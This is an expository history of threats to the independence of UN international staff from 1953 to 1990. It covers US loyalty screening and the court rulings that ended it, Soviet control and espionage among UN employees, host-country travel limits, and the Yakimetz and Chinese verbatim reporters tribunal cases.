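The awards angered the Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee, which reopened its hearings in September 1953. Its chairman wanted to know how people who had refused to answer questions could receive "large money indemnities", and whether American contributions to the UN were going to Communist agents.

According to the summary of the International Court of Justice's *Effects of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1954), Hammarskjöld asked the Assembly for $179,420 to pay the awards. Some delegates questioned whether the Assembly had to agree. Canada, Colombia and the United Kingdom proposed in the United Nations budget committee that the Court decide, and on 9 December the Assembly asked for an advisory opinion. *Dismissals by UN*, a newspaper report from The Hague, records that the United States and Greece argued there for a right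 to refuse payment, while France, Britain and the Netherlands argued against it.

On 13 July 1954 the International Court of Justice held, by nine votes to three, that the Assembly could not refuse on any ground to pay compensation the Tribunal awarded. It reasoned that the Assembly had set up the Tribunal as an independent court whose judgments were final. The losing party in each case was the UN, because the Secretary-General signs staff contracts on its behalf, and the judgment also bound the Assembly as an organ of the UN. The American side objected that a body could not be bound by something it had created. The Court answered that the Charter's demand for a competent and honest staff implied a power to give them a real court. It also held that the Assembly could not use its control of the budget to refuse payment, since it has to provide money for obligations the UN already has.

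The three dissenters were Alejandro Alvarez of Chile, Levi Carneiro of Brazil and Green Hackworth of the United States. The UN evidently paid in the end, because in 1956 former staff returned to the United Nations Administrative Tribunal to argue about US income tax on their lump sums.

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education and culture, had a similar dispute in Paris. Several Americans there refused to answer the Loyalty Board's questions or appear before it. Luther Evans, the American who headed the agency, then declined to renew their fixed-term contracts. In 1955 the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which heard UNESCO's staff cases, ruled for the employees, holding that the head of an international organization could not help carry out one member state's policy in this way. The International Court upheld the tribunal's jurisdiction in 1956. These rulings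 gave staff on short contracts much better protection than the UN's own tribunal had given them three years before.

### How American courts ended the scheme

The loyalty checks continued for another thirty years. In 1970 the FBI investigated David Ozonoff, a doctor, before the World Health Organization hired him for six months to write a monograph. When he wanted to work there again, the organization would not consider him without a new clearance, and he sued.

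Breyer (1984) wrote the appeals court's opinion in Ozonoff's favour in *Ozonoff v. Berzak*. The order allowed the Board to count "advocacy of revolution" and advocacy of sedition against an applicant, and the First Amendment protects much of the speech these words cover. The government replied that the Board's findings were only advisory. Breyer thought this made little difference, because anyone who wanted the job would avoid saying things that might keep them from getting a clearance. He also found that foreign policy did not justify the check, since Ozonoff wanted to fight disease, not represent the United States. The court limited its ruling to applicants to the World Health Organization.

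William Hinton, a farmer who had written several books on China, brought the case that ended the clearance scheme. The Food and Agriculture Organization hired him in 1980, 1981 and 1982 to advise on grasslands in Inner Mongolia, and the US government cleared him each time. In 1983 he did not receive clearance and did not get the job. He returned to the same project as an employee of the Chinese government.

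In *Hinton v. Devine*, Troutman (1986) struck down the entire order. The judge found that it defined neither "loyalty" nor "derogatory information", and that the Board's power to send information before a hearing made the hearing a sham. The judge also found that the government had not tried to identify which posts were sensitive, and treated every American in an international organization as a "de facto" representative of the United States.

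The government's lawyers also argued that if the UN put an American with the wrong opinions on a team meant to balance the interests of member states, it might mistakenly assume that American interests were represented. Troutman took this as an admission that the test was political orthodoxy. The argument also contradicts the Charter, under which an American on a UN team does not represent American interests.

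Roy (1986), in *U.S. Loyalty Program for Certain UN Employees Declared Unconstitutional*, reports that the judge also barred the government from advising any international organization on the loyalty of any US citizen. The government appealed, then moved to withdraw the appeal. Neither American court relied on Article 100. The Americans won because the US Constitution protected them, and officials from countries without courts that enforce such protections would not have had this remedy.

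### Whether the investigations found any spies

The scheme worked mainly by keeping people from being hired. Troutman quotes a witness who told Congress that by 1963 the UN had dismissed only one person on loyalty grounds. But the UN did not put Americans on its payroll until their investigations were complete, and the witness explained that "in many instances they determine not to select for that particular reason". Rejected applicants had no contract to enforce, so they could not go to the Administrative Tribunal, whose 1953 judgments had protected existing staff.

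Dependence also played a part, since staff knew they could lose their jobs for refusing to answer a senator, and the UN relied on American money. There is no sign that Washington used the scheme to instruct staff in their work. This made the scheme harder to challenge under Article 100, although the article's ban on influencing staff still applied.

By November 1953, two grand juries had investigated Americans at the UN without indicting anyone. The one dismissal reported by 1963 was for doubtful loyalty, which is much easier to establish than espionage. Some spies may have escaped prosecution, because prosecutors need evidence they can show in court and intelligence agencies often refuse to release theirs. Even so, investigating every American on the staff produced little. The loyalty checks also left out officials of other nationalities, including the Soviet staff, whom Washington handled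 with travel limits and expulsions.

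## Soviet officials under Moscow's control

The United States and the Soviet Union both vetted their nationals before the UN hired them. The United States mostly left its nationals alone afterwards, while the Soviet Union watched its own more closely. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Soviet Presence in the U.N. Secretariat* (1985) gives the most detailed account of how it did so. American intelligence agencies wrote the report for the committee when some senators wanted to restrict Soviet staff, and the agencies rarely gave their sources. Parts of the report agree with the UN's personnel files and staff statistics, but readers have to trust the agencies for the rest.

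### How Moscow chose and supervised its officials

Soviet citizens did not apply for UN jobs themselves. According to the agencies, the Foreign Ministry told other ministries which posts would soon be vacant and prepared the nominations. Ministries came to treat certain posts as their own. The Health Ministry, for example, supplied doctors to the World Health Organization. The KGB, the Soviet security service, and the GRU, the army's intelligence service, put forward some of their own officers with invented work histories. The KGB then checked the candidates' backgrounds, and the Central Committee of the Communist Party had to approve every candidate. The choice of the most senior Soviet official, an Under-Secretary-General, went to the Politburo, the party's ruling body.

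Personal connections mattered too. In 1983 three children of high-ranking Foreign Ministry officials worked in the Secretariat in New York. When U Thant invited Viktor Lesiovskiy, a KGB officer, to be his assistant, the KGB won the right to nominate Lesiovskiy's successor, over the Foreign Ministry's objections. The post was on the Secretary-General's own staff, and the Charter gave neither the KGB nor the ministry any right to fill it.

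Moscow sent its nationals to the UN only on secondment and rotated them between short contracts there and jobs in Soviet ministries. An official who wanted to stay at the UN against his government's wishes was in a weak position, as Vladimir Yakimetz found after he asked for American asylum in 1983.

A Soviet official newly arrived at the UN checked in with his boss at the Soviet mission before he reported to his UN office. Diplomats at the mission gave him instructions, reviewed his UN work and appraised him. He belonged to a Communist Party group, and a KGB security officer watched him with the help of informants. He had to report every contact with a foreigner, even at work. Many Soviets avoided meeting Western friends in the UN's coffee shops so that they would not be seen and have to write a report. Once a year he had to assess his post's value to the Soviet operation.

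The diplomat in this report's opening example had to ask a UN official for her draft. He would not have needed to ask a Soviet official, because the mission routinely saw the work of Soviet staff.

### The surrender of UN salaries

Each Soviet employee handed his whole UN salary to a finance clerk at the mission. The clerk gave him back what a mission employee of the same rank earned, plus 10 per cent. If he lived outside the Soviet compound he also got a rent allowance, which usually did not cover the rent. When he left the UN, he turned over the money he had paid into its pension fund.

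According to the agencies, this began in the early 1960s, when the Soviet ambassador to Austria complained that diplomats fresh from college were earning three times his salary at international organizations and buying Western cars. His fellow members of the Central Committee backed him.

By the 1980s the practice brought Moscow an estimated $20 million a year in hard currency, or about $26,000 for each employee. Other member states paid 90 per cent of these salaries through their UN contributions, so they were in effect subsidizing the Soviet missions. The agencies that made the estimate did not show how they reached it.

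The loss of independence mattered more to the officials than the money. A UN salary should free officials from depending on their governments, but Soviet officials depended on the mission's clerk for their income and on the mission's appraisal for their next job. Moscow therefore combined selection, dependence and instruction to control its nationals. This system was much harder to resist than American screening, because an American who had passed the loyalty check could still ignore the State Department in her daily work.

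### From 34 officials to several hundred

The Senate committee's report divides the history of Soviet staffing at the UN into three phases. From 1945 to 1954 Moscow saw the UN as a pro-American body and feared that its citizens would defect, so it sent only a few senior officials to monitor the organization. From 1954 to 1970 it sought key positions. Khrushchev expected decolonization to bring in many new members and change the UN's character, and he demanded more posts. The first people he sent were poorly qualified. After 1970 Moscow refined its methods until, in the agencies' view, Soviet staff worked "reasonably well" as an arm of the Foreign Ministry and the intelligence services.

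The slow start of Soviet staffing is also clear from UN files. In *Position of U.S.S.R. Nationals in the Secretariat*, the UN's acting director of personnel, McDiarmid (1958), counted 34 Soviets in internationally recruited posts in March 1958, up from 28 in May 1957. Another 29 worked as translators, interpreters and other language staff. The UN's desirable range for Soviet staff, calculated under an older formula than today's, was 136 to 181.

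These numbers are hard to compare with the best-known figure in the Senate report, 773 Soviets in 1984, because that total covers every kind of staff across the whole UN system. It includes 469 at the UN itself, 69 at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, and 59 at UNESCO. *By Breaking the Rules, Moscow Keeps a Tight Grip on the U.N.* (Lichenstein, 1986), a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, gives a figure more comparable to the early ones.

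| Date | Soviet staff | Posts counted | Desirable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1958 | 34 | Internationally recruited posts at the UN, without language staff | 136–181 |
| 1984 | 773 | All posts in the UN system | None |
| June 1985 | 176 | Professional posts at the UN under geographical distribution | 175–237 |

On the comparable counts, Soviet staff grew about fivefold in 27 years.

The agencies and Lichenstein both thought Moscow kept its numbers low on purpose, because a state that could claim to be underrepresented had a better case for filling its old posts with its own people. The 1985 figure, one post above the minimum, fits this idea. In the 1950s, however, the UN's files show that UN officials kept the number down. J. A. C. Robertson, McDiarmid's predecessor, went to Moscow in 1957 to interview candidates and called some of them "hopeless". Without telling the Russians, he and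 his colleagues set a target of 40 Soviet officials and planned to stop there until the quality improved. The target was less than a third of the minimum the UN itself had calculated, so the Soviet Union had a real grievance over posts when Khrushchev attacked the Secretariat in 1960.

Hammarskjöld also tried to reduce Moscow's control over the staff it did send. In November 1957 his office told the Soviet mission that he would consider Soviet nationals for permanent contracts, starting with language staff, if Moscow promised not to recall them and to release them from any duty to return to a government job. He offered to get the Soviet government's agreement before considering any individual, which would still have let it veto who became independent of it. By March 1958 Soviet diplomats had hinted at a positive answer but had not formally replied.

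According to Lichenstein, 442 of the 446 Soviets on the UN staff in September 1985 had fixed-term contracts. He gives this as 96.8 per cent, but it is 99 per cent, so one of his figures is wrong. Either way, almost all the Soviets had fixed-term rather than career contracts, compared with about 30 per cent of the Secretariat as a whole.

### Whether a quarter were intelligence officers

The most quoted claim in the Senate report is that about a quarter of the Soviets in the Secretariat were intelligence officers. Senator William Roth, who was sponsoring a bill to restrict them, said a week before the report's release that 200 of 800 Soviet employees were spies. In the Los Angeles Times' *200 Soviets on U.N. Staff Are Spies, Report to Say*, UN spokesman Joseph Sills replied that the UN had employed only 427 Soviets the previous September, but said Roth might be right if he was counting agencies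 such as UNESCO. A quarter of the 427 would be just over 100 people.

The agencies did not say how they arrived at a quarter, or how they distinguished intelligence officers from officials who did favours for the KGB. They claimed that the KGB and GRU had "co-opted" many more Soviets and that all of them had to help the KGB when asked. Lichenstein, also without a source, put the share of agents among Soviet and East European staff combined at 35 to 50 per cent. He may have included people whom the agencies would have called co-opted.

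The estimate that a quarter of Soviet UN staff were intelligence officers is plausible, but it is best treated as an informed guess. The KGB nominated candidates for UN posts, and UN status was useful cover because it let Soviet staff travel around the United States when Soviet diplomats could not. American agencies could also question defectors and watch suspects in New York. But the Senate report describes only two Soviet UN employees whom the United States had caught collecting information, and the agencies had good reason to choose the higher of two estimates.

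Whether a Soviet official worked for the KGB also matters less to the UN than to the host country. If the intelligence agencies were right about how the Soviet mission supervised its nationals, an honest economist with no link to the KGB still took orders from his government and showed it his drafts, which broke Article 100 just as spying did. The evidence for this control is better than the evidence for spying. The UN's own statistics show that nearly all Soviet officials were on secondment, and the most senior Soviet to defect from the UN admitted that he had taken orders.

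### Espionage and distorted work

Anatoliy Andreyev, a Soviet intelligence officer, worked as a librarian at the UN. In 1973 he met a civilian employee of the US military at a librarians' conference on Long Island. The two exchanged unclassified documents for a year, and then Andreyev offered the man money for particular classified ones. Andreyev left the country after the United States quietly protested. His spying was directed at the United States, and nothing suggests that his library work suffered.

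The other Soviet the report describes, Kirill Chekotillo of the GRU, worked in the UN's political department and toured American research institutes. He posed as a German working for the UN on the law of the sea negotiations, and learned how far American oceanographic research had advanced. He resigned after the United States complained to the Secretary-General.

A paper for the 1983 UN trade and development conference in Belgrade is a case of distortion. The CIA's *Soviets in the UN System* (1984) identifies it as TD/275, a staff report on international financial and monetary issues, and cites it as an example of Moscow using well-placed Soviet staff to praise Soviet aid and attack the West. The United States protested sharply. US intelligence agencies are not neutral judges of a paper that criticized Western aid, but the UN published it, so anyone can compare its claims with the aid figures.

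The CIA's other example is weaker. It claimed that a Soviet official in the Secretariat had sidetracked the UN's investigation of "yellow rain", a substance that the United States said was a toxic weapon used by the Soviet Union's allies in South-East Asia. Independent scientists later argued that the yellow spots were mostly bee droppings. The investigation may have been inconclusive because there was no weapon to find.

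Some Soviet officials served their government more openly. During a debate on the Congo in January 1962, the Soviet Under-Secretary-General passed five pencilled notes to the Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin, and non-Communist delegates complained. In 1978 Swiss and French schoolchildren holding their yearly mock General Assembly in the UN's Geneva building voted to remove the separate seats of Ukraine and Byelorussia, both parts of the Soviet Union. The next morning the Soviet ambassador told the building's director, Luigi Cottafavi, to stop the event. Cottafavi explained that it did not commit the UN to anything. When the children arrived, the doors were locked. Vladimir Lobachev, the Soviet head of conference services, had closed the building without consulting Cottafavi.

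Soviet officials had run the department that served the Security Council almost since the UN's founding. By 1984, according to academic studies that the CIA cites, other states had "effectively neutralized" Soviet influence there by setting up other offices to do the sensitive work. This limited the harm, but the UN was paying for a department that member states avoided, and honest Soviets in it had less to do.

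### Shevchenko and Zakharov

Arkady Shevchenko, a protégé of the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, spied for the United States while running the UN's Department of Political and Security Council Affairs as Under-Secretary-General in the 1970s. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Book Tells How Ex-Gromyko Aide Helped Break Secret Codes*, his memoir dates the spying from the autumn of 1975 to April 1978. A reviewer in the New York Review of Books wrote that it had apparently begun in 1973.

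*Clues Are Offered Shevchenko Riddle* (Teltsch, 1978), in the New York Times, reported that Shevchenko had recently signed a new two-year contract with the UN. On 11 April 1978, a UN spokesman announced that Shevchenko was staying away from his office and had mentioned differences with his government, according to The Independent's *Obituary*. He then defected, the highest-ranking Soviet diplomat to do so in the Cold War.

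In his memoir, Shevchenko quoted the UN oath and admitted that he had deceived the organization as his Soviet superiors required. He also broke the oath by working for the CIA. Washington complained for years that Moscow gave orders to UN officials, yet it recruited the most senior Soviet among them when it had the chance, which Article 100 also forbids.

Shevchenko's case also shows the limits of Soviet control. Moscow had chosen him at the highest level, paid him, appraised him and watched him, yet he passed secrets for more than two years. His memoir describes no major intelligence success, so it is hard to say how much Moscow lost. Defectors like him were probably among the American agencies' sources for the 1985 report. They knew the system from the inside, but they also had reasons to please the Americans.

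Gennadi Zakharov was a physicist on the Secretariat's staff. On 23 August 1986 the FBI arrested him on a subway platform in Queens after he paid a student, who was working with the FBI, for classified papers about a jet engine. A week later the KGB arrested Nicholas Daniloff, an American reporter in Moscow. The two governments reached a settlement at the end of September, under which Daniloff went home and Zakharov pleaded no contest and left the United States.

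The FBI could arrest Zakharov because ordinary UN staff like him have immunity only for their official acts, which do not include buying secrets. Diplomats at the Soviet mission had full diplomatic immunity, so the United States could only expel them.

### Travel limits for UN staff

On 16 August 1985 Congress extended the limits on Soviet diplomats to Soviet UN staff. Under the old text in the U.S. Code, the Secretary of State had to hold Secretariat employees of a given nationality to all the conditions that applied to their country's mission, unless he found that national security and foreign policy required an exception.

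Two weeks later the United States sent the UN the rules. The UN's *Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country* (1986), which covers the disputes of 1985, summarizes them. They applied to UN staff from the Soviet Union, Byelorussia, Ukraine, Afghanistan, Cuba, Iran, Libya and Vietnam. Staff traveling more than 25 miles from Columbus Circle in Manhattan had to book through the State Department and submit a detailed itinerary two days ahead. For Libyans the limit was New York City. Private trips needed American approval, and the United States reserved the right to decide whether a trip was really official.

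Pérez de Cuéllar objected that the rules discriminated among his staff by nationality alone and limited his choice of whom to send on UN business inside the United States. He also thought the limits on private travel were too burdensome and the rules as a whole were contrary to the Charter and the 1947 agreement on the UN's headquarters. The Soviet delegate agreed and said that the United States was violating the part of Article 100 that binds governments.

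The French delegate answered that the headquarters agreement gave UN staff no right to move freely around the United States, and that anyone who quoted Article 100 should quote all of it. The Soviet Union treated its nationals at the UN as its own employees while asking the United States to treat them as international officials. But Soviet conduct did not justify the American rules. If Soviet officials had taken orders from Moscow, the remedy was to discipline them individually. The rules also covered a Soviet translator who had never done anything for the KGB, and Cubans, Iranians and Libyans about whom the Senate report offered hardly any evidence.

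Vietnam's delegate said that nobody had brought spying charges to the Secretary-General's attention. If the Senate report is right about Chekotillo, the United States had done so successfully at least once. According to the agencies, Pérez de Cuéllar had also blocked some Soviet personnel moves, but he needed Soviet support for his diplomacy. The UN could therefore discipline Soviet officials, but not reliably, and the United States chose a rule that did not depend on the Secretary-General.

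The American delegate said that official travel did not need prior approval. The host-country committee took no side and urged both parties to find a solution. On 30 April 1994, Congress repealed the provision on UN staff.

Travel limits could hinder someone like Chekotillo, who went from one research institute to another, but they could not have stopped Zakharov, who met his contact a few miles from his office. Dewey (1986) reported in *Soviet Espionage at the United Nations*, another Heritage Foundation paper, that American officials privately admitted some Soviets probably broke the rules without being punished.

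### Cuts to the Soviet missions

The United States had a separate dispute with the Soviet missions, whose members openly represented their governments and owed the UN no loyalty. It argued that the missions were far larger than their UN work required, and on 7 March 1986 it told the Soviet, Ukrainian and Byelorussian missions to cut their combined staff to 170 by April 1988. Dewey puts the combined staff before the cuts at 275.

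The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country* (1986) contains the UN Legal Counsel's opinion that a mission's size should be "reasonable and normal", but that the host could not decide alone what that meant and any dispute called for consultation. No host country had previously demanded a ceiling on the size of a mission to the UN. The Soviet Union accepted the Secretary-General's offer to help and said that the United States had turned it down. On 17 September, while Zakharov's case was still open, the United States told 25 members of the Soviet mission to leave.

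The Heritage Foundation's *New Measures Needed to Fight Anti-U.S. Spying* quotes a senior FBI official as saying of the American measures, "We've hurt them." He may have been right, but he was judging his own side's work, and the remark does not show how much of the damage came from the expulsions and how much from the travel rules. Expelling mission diplomats probably hurt the KGB more, since the mission ran the system.

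Neither measure made Soviet UN officials more independent of Moscow. Officials who needed American permission to leave New York still had to surrender their salaries and report their conversations.

### Career contracts and exclusive preserves

In June 1988, three years after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, the Soviet Union announced that its nationals could join the UN on long-term contracts. Hammarskjöld had asked for this in 1957. The change also threatened the exclusive preserve, a practice that had served Moscow well.

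The General Assembly's 1980 resolution against reserving posts for particular states made an exception for states whose nationals served mainly on fixed-term contracts. If such a state's representation would otherwise suffer, the Secretary-General was to continue letting a compatriot replace a departing official. The Soviet Union fit this exception well because it sent almost everyone on fixed terms. Secondment therefore gave Moscow control of the official and a claim to his post after he left.

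The legal scholar Meron writes in *“Exclusive Preserves” and the New Soviet Policy Toward the UN Secretariat* (1991) that several influential states, including the United States, reserved senior posts for their nationals, but the Soviet Union did so most persistently and for the widest range of posts. It sent the Secretary-General a very short list of names, and he chose from it.

The new policy changed little at first. By June 1990 only 5 of the 190 Soviet nationals in posts under geographical distribution were career staff, and 3 of the 5 were Ukrainian or Byelorussian. By the end of the year 9 of 194 were career staff. The Soviet Union was no longer underrepresented and had reached the middle of its desirable range, but it still sent short lists for all the posts it regarded as its own. The Secretary-General still accepted these lists. He did not advertise those posts at professional level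 and above, although he advertised most of the posts that other states claimed.

Part of the delay was the UN's fault. Moscow could permit career contracts, but as long as the UN filled Soviet posts from Moscow's lists, most of those posts would go to people Moscow had chosen. The UN had its own reason to keep using the lists. In November 1990 its head of personnel, Abdou Ciss, told the Assembly's budget committee that some countries might end up with too few staff, or none, if their nationals did not replace one another. Other states also seconded officials. In July 1990 about 500 UN officials at professional level and above were on loan from their governments, and seven states had supplied roughly 430 of them.

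## When a government recalls its nationals: Yakimetz and the Chinese verbatim reporters

Between 1983 and 1990 the UN let the contracts of four officials expire after they had fallen out with their home governments. Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet citizen, had asked the United States for asylum. Rong Qiu, Kefu Zhou and Jiping Yao, Chinese verbatim reporters who wrote the word-for-word records of UN meetings, had broken with Beijing in 1989. The UN had listed all four as on secondment from their governments. They did their jobs well, and their departments had wanted to keep them. All four took their cases to the UN Administrative Tribunal, which ruled against Yakimetz and in favor of the three reporters.

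### Yakimetz asks for asylum

Yakimetz joined the UN in 1977 to revise Russian translations and moved in 1981 to an office that planned UN programmes. At the end of 1982 the UN extended his contract by a year. According to the United Nations (1987) summary of his case, the head of his office told him on 8 February 1983 that he would ask for another extension. Yakimetz applied for asylum the next day. On 10 February he resigned from his positions in the Soviet government and told Secretary-General Pérez de Cuéllar that he planned to settle in the United States. By Yakimetz's account, the Soviet government had expected him to come home and meant to nominate someone else for his post.

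Pérez de Cuéllar soon barred him from the headquarters buildings, and the ban lasted until his contract ended on 26 December. In comments later sent to the International Court of Justice, the UN Legal Counsel explained that Yakimetz was at the centre of a controversy between two member states and that his presence might have disrupted the Secretariat.

In October Yakimetz asked for an extension or, preferably, a career appointment. He relied on a 1982 General Assembly resolution under which officials with five years of good service on fixed-term contracts must receive "every reasonable consideration" for a career appointment. The UN turned him down in November. On 21 December it explained that, because he had come on secondment, his position differed from that of most staff and his name could not go to the board that reviewed such appointments. Early in January the New York Times quoted Pérez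 de Cuéllar's executive assistant as saying that an extension had needed Soviet consent and that "the Soviets refused".

### Judgement No. 333

The Tribunal ruled against Yakimetz in June 1984, with one of its three members dissenting. It treated secondment as an agreement among the government, the UN and the official that could be changed only with the consent of all three. It therefore held that Yakimetz's resignation from Soviet service did not make him an ordinary UN official, and that he had no right to expect a renewal without Moscow's agreement.

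A career appointment would have been a new contract, so the Tribunal dealt with it separately. Pérez de Cuéllar could offer one but was only required to consider it. The Tribunal let him decide how to consider it and accepted his assurance that he had done so, but criticized him for not telling Yakimetz this clearly at the time.

The Tribunal also cited a "widely held belief" that officials who break their ties with their country no longer meet the conditions for UN employment. The belief came from remarks by some delegates in the Assembly's budget committee in 1953, and the Assembly never adopted it. It would be a dangerous rule, because a government could end an official's UN career by making it unsafe for him to go home.

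Yakimetz had a precedent in Rosescu, a case the International Labour Organization's tribunal had decided a few years earlier. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency had reversed a decision about one of his officials to satisfy a member state, and the tribunal found that the reversal was not in the agency's interest. The UN's Legal Counsel argued that Pérez de Cuéllar had not reversed any decision. He added that governments had lobbied on both sides, so any decision would have pleased one side.

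That is true, but a decision is independent if the organization makes it for its own reasons, regardless of which government likes the result. The distinction also favours governments that object early. If the Soviet Union had objected only after Pérez de Cuéllar approved an extension, Yakimetz would have had a much better case.

### The International Court and Schwebel's dissent

A UN committee that reviewed complaints about the Tribunal's judgments asked the International Court of Justice two questions. The first was whether the Tribunal had failed to exercise its jurisdiction by not deciding if there was a legal impediment to employing Yakimetz further. The second was whether the Tribunal had made an error of law relating to the Charter. On 27 May 1987 the Court answered no to the first question unanimously and to the second by eleven votes to three.

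The Court said it would not retry the case. On the first question, it reasoned that the Tribunal had found Pérez de Cuéllar free to offer a career appointment, which implied that there was no legal impediment. But the Court admitted that the Tribunal had not been entirely clear, and the judgment's supporters disagreed on this point. Yakimetz pointed out that the Soviet Union read the judgment as finding legal impediments to keeping him, while the UN told the Court there were none.

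On the second question, the Court noted that the Tribunal had not asked for evidence of when or how Pérez de Cuéllar had considered Yakimetz. It accepted that the Tribunal could have concluded that Soviet consent weighed more heavily than he admitted. But any mistake by the Tribunal on this point would have been about the facts, and the Court was looking for errors about the Charter. Yakimetz had also complained of Soviet pressure on the Secretary-General. The Court saw no evidence that a state had broken its obligations under Article 100, and added that the Tribunal could not have ruled on a state's conduct even if there had been some.

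The American, British and Norwegian judges dissented. The Soviet and Chinese judges voted with the majority, but the Italian and Japanese judges did too, so the vote did not simply follow Cold War lines.

*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel* (1987) argued that Pérez de Cuéllar had not considered Yakimetz for a career appointment at all. The American judge's best evidence was the letter of 21 December, which gave the secondment as the reason Yakimetz's name could not go forward. He also doubted that the UN was seriously considering a permanent job for a man it had barred from the cafeteria. Yakimetz formally applied for a permanent post on 9 January 1984 and never got a reply. The only evidence that he had been considered was Pérez de Cuéllar's assurance, given after Yakimetz had gone to court.

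Schwebel relied on Article 100's ban on actions that might reflect on an official's independence, without accusing the Secretary-General of taking orders from Moscow. If Pérez de Cuéllar treated the lack of Soviet consent as decisive, Schwebel argued, he had handed part of his responsibility to a government. Canada similarly argued to the Court that secondment gives an official the right to return to his old job but does not give his government a veto over UN staffing.

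Schwebel was more convincing on the facts. The majority had a better case for limiting its own role, since it was reviewing another court's judgment, although Schwebel quoted earlier opinions in which the Court had claimed full freedom to examine the facts. The UN Administrative Tribunal returned to the case that October in its three-page *Judgement no. 393* (1987). After the Court's two answers, the Tribunal had no reason to change its ruling.

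### The reporters break with Beijing

The UN Administrative Tribunal's *Judgement No. 482* describes the case of the three Chinese reporters, Qiu, Zhou and Yao. They had trained on a UN course at the Beijing Institute of Foreign Languages, which paid their stipends on the UN's behalf. After they passed the UN's recruitment examination in 1984, the UN hired them in New York on five-year contracts. It promoted them two years later and rated their work "very good" or "excellent".

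On 1 May 1989 their department asked for probationary appointments for six Chinese reporters, including Qiu and Yao. Such an appointment was the usual step towards a career contract. The department recommended Zhou for one in late June. By then the Chinese army had crushed the student demonstrations in Beijing. Qiu and Yao joined protests against the repression, and Zhou, by his own account, sent his resignation to the Chinese foreign ministry that June.

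In August, instead of acting on the recommendations, the UN asked the Chinese mission to extend the three men's secondments by two years. The mission agreed to extend them only until 31 December and promised to recommend successors. The Tribunal never learned why the UN had dropped its first plan. The only trace of the change was a personnel officer's handwritten note dated 10 August, and the judges found that the documents did not support the UN's later explanation.

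In the autumn, Chinese diplomats telephoned Federico Riesco, a director in the UN's personnel office, and approached him in conference rooms. They told him that China wanted to keep rotating its nationals through the language posts. Nobody kept a record of these conversations. Meanwhile, the reporters asked for career appointments and said they would be in danger if they had to go home. Qiu offered to resign at once from any post he held in China. On 12 December Riesco refused all three reporters but gave them an extra month to make plans.

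Two days later the reporters wrote to Pérez de Cuéllar that the real reason Beijing wanted them gone was that they had refused "its repeated demands for our salaries". The Chinese mission, like the Soviet one, made its nationals hand over money from their UN salaries, and the three had paid in the past. They also said Beijing was letting the three other reporters who had joined with them stay. If so, this undermines the rotation explanation, because a rule that everyone goes home after five years would have applied to all six. The Tribunal did not decide whether the salary dispute was the cause, so that explanation rests on the reporters' word.

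### The Secretary-General's reasons

On 15 January 1990 the acting head of UN administration replied for Pérez de Cuéllar. He assured the reporters that they had received every reasonable consideration, and explained why the answer was still no:

- Chinese delegates were the main users of the Chinese language services, and they had to be confident that the staff would report their statements fairly.
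- The services could not work efficiently if political quarrels set members of staff against one another.
- Rotation had proved effective and had made the Beijing course possible. If the course ended, it would be "immensely difficult" to recruit qualified staff.

The argument about confidence is the best of these. An ambassador may reasonably wonder whether a reporter who has publicly condemned his own government will slant the ambassador's words. But delegates can read the record of their own speeches and ask for corrections, so a biased reporter would soon be noticed. If a government's loss of confidence were enough reason for removal, any government could remove any of its nationals by announcing that it no longer trusted them.

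### Judgement No. 482

The Tribunal decided the case on 25 May 1990, with three judges who had not sat in the Yakimetz case. They first considered whether the reporters had really been on secondment. Under the Tribunal's rulings in Higgins (1964) and Levcik (1974), a seconded official has a right to return to his original job and keeps his rights to promotion and a pension there. Documents must set out the terms and length of the secondment, and everyone concerned must agree to them. The Secretary-General has to take the government's decision into account only if these conditions are met.

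The reporters met none of these conditions. The UN could show only a line in each letter of appointment, "on secondment from the Government of China". It had no agreement with Beijing and no description of the jobs the men were supposed to return to. Zhou had never had a job before he entered the Institute. Yao's last employer was an agricultural college in Shanghai, and Qiu had left a state trading company in 1978 to become a student. The judges concluded that the UN had acted against Article 100 by asking for China's consent to renew the contracts and using China's refusal as a reason not to renew them.

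The judges accepted that the Secretary-General may consult governments about staff, but held that he may not simply defer to them. They found that he had refused the career appointments because the Chinese mission believed that rotation ruled them out. They did not object to rotation itself, provided that it used real secondments and did not exclude career appointments.

The judges also rejected the UN's other reasons. Nobody had complained about the reporters' work, even in 1989, and nobody had accused them of quarrelling with colleagues. The judges said the UN was trying the reporters "for their imputed intentions". They called the threat to the Beijing course "pure speculation", and asked why the department would have recommended career-track appointments on 1 May if such a threat existed. The last argument is weak, because the repression and the protests came after 1 May and Beijing's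 attitude could easily have hardened.

The Tribunal ordered the UN to give the three men career appointments from 1 February 1990. Pérez de Cuéllar could instead choose within thirty days to pay each man three years' net base salary, a year more than the usual maximum. The judges justified the higher sum partly by citing the UN's vacillation, which they called a "particularly painful mental ordeal". Knox (1991), in *Qiu v. Secretary-General of the United Nations*, reports that all three got the appointments.

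Jerome Ackerman, one of the judges, added that the men had been denied due process. He also regretted that the affair might even appear to be connected with their humanitarian pleas. The Chinese mission's correspondence with Pérez de Cuéllar is not fully known, because the UN claimed that some of it was privileged and the Tribunal decided the case without ruling on the claim.

### Why the reporters won and Yakimetz lost

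The outcomes differed partly because Yakimetz had held positions in the Soviet government and the Tribunal accepted his secondment as real, while the reporters were seconded in name only. If China had drawn up proper agreements, the reporters would probably have lost on the renewal of their contracts. They could still have won on the career appointments, because the judges did not let the Secretary-General adopt a government's objection as his own, even where a secondment was genuine.

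The two panels also meant different things by "every reasonable consideration". The Yakimetz panel accepted the Secretary-General's statement that he had given it. In the reporters' case, in 1990, the judges compared his reasons with the files and rejected each one. Officials had no right to the job itself in either case, but the 1990 panel required the UN to have true reasons of its own.

The 1990 test is clearly better, but it works only if the organization gives reasons. The UN told the reporters why it was refusing them, so the judges could check its reasons. It had told Yakimetz much less. These two results alone might lead a Secretary-General to explain refusals less fully.

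### How a renewable contract creates dependence

The officials in both cases depended on their governments because they had fixed-term contracts, which the UN would not renew without their governments' consent. Nobody in either case claimed that a government had told them what to write. But an official on such a contract knows from the first day when it ends. He also knows that renewal will be decided by the same diplomats who ask him for part of his salary or a look at a draft, and who may hear that he has been to a demonstration. In August 1989 the Chinese mission only had to answer a letter from the UN to make that decision.

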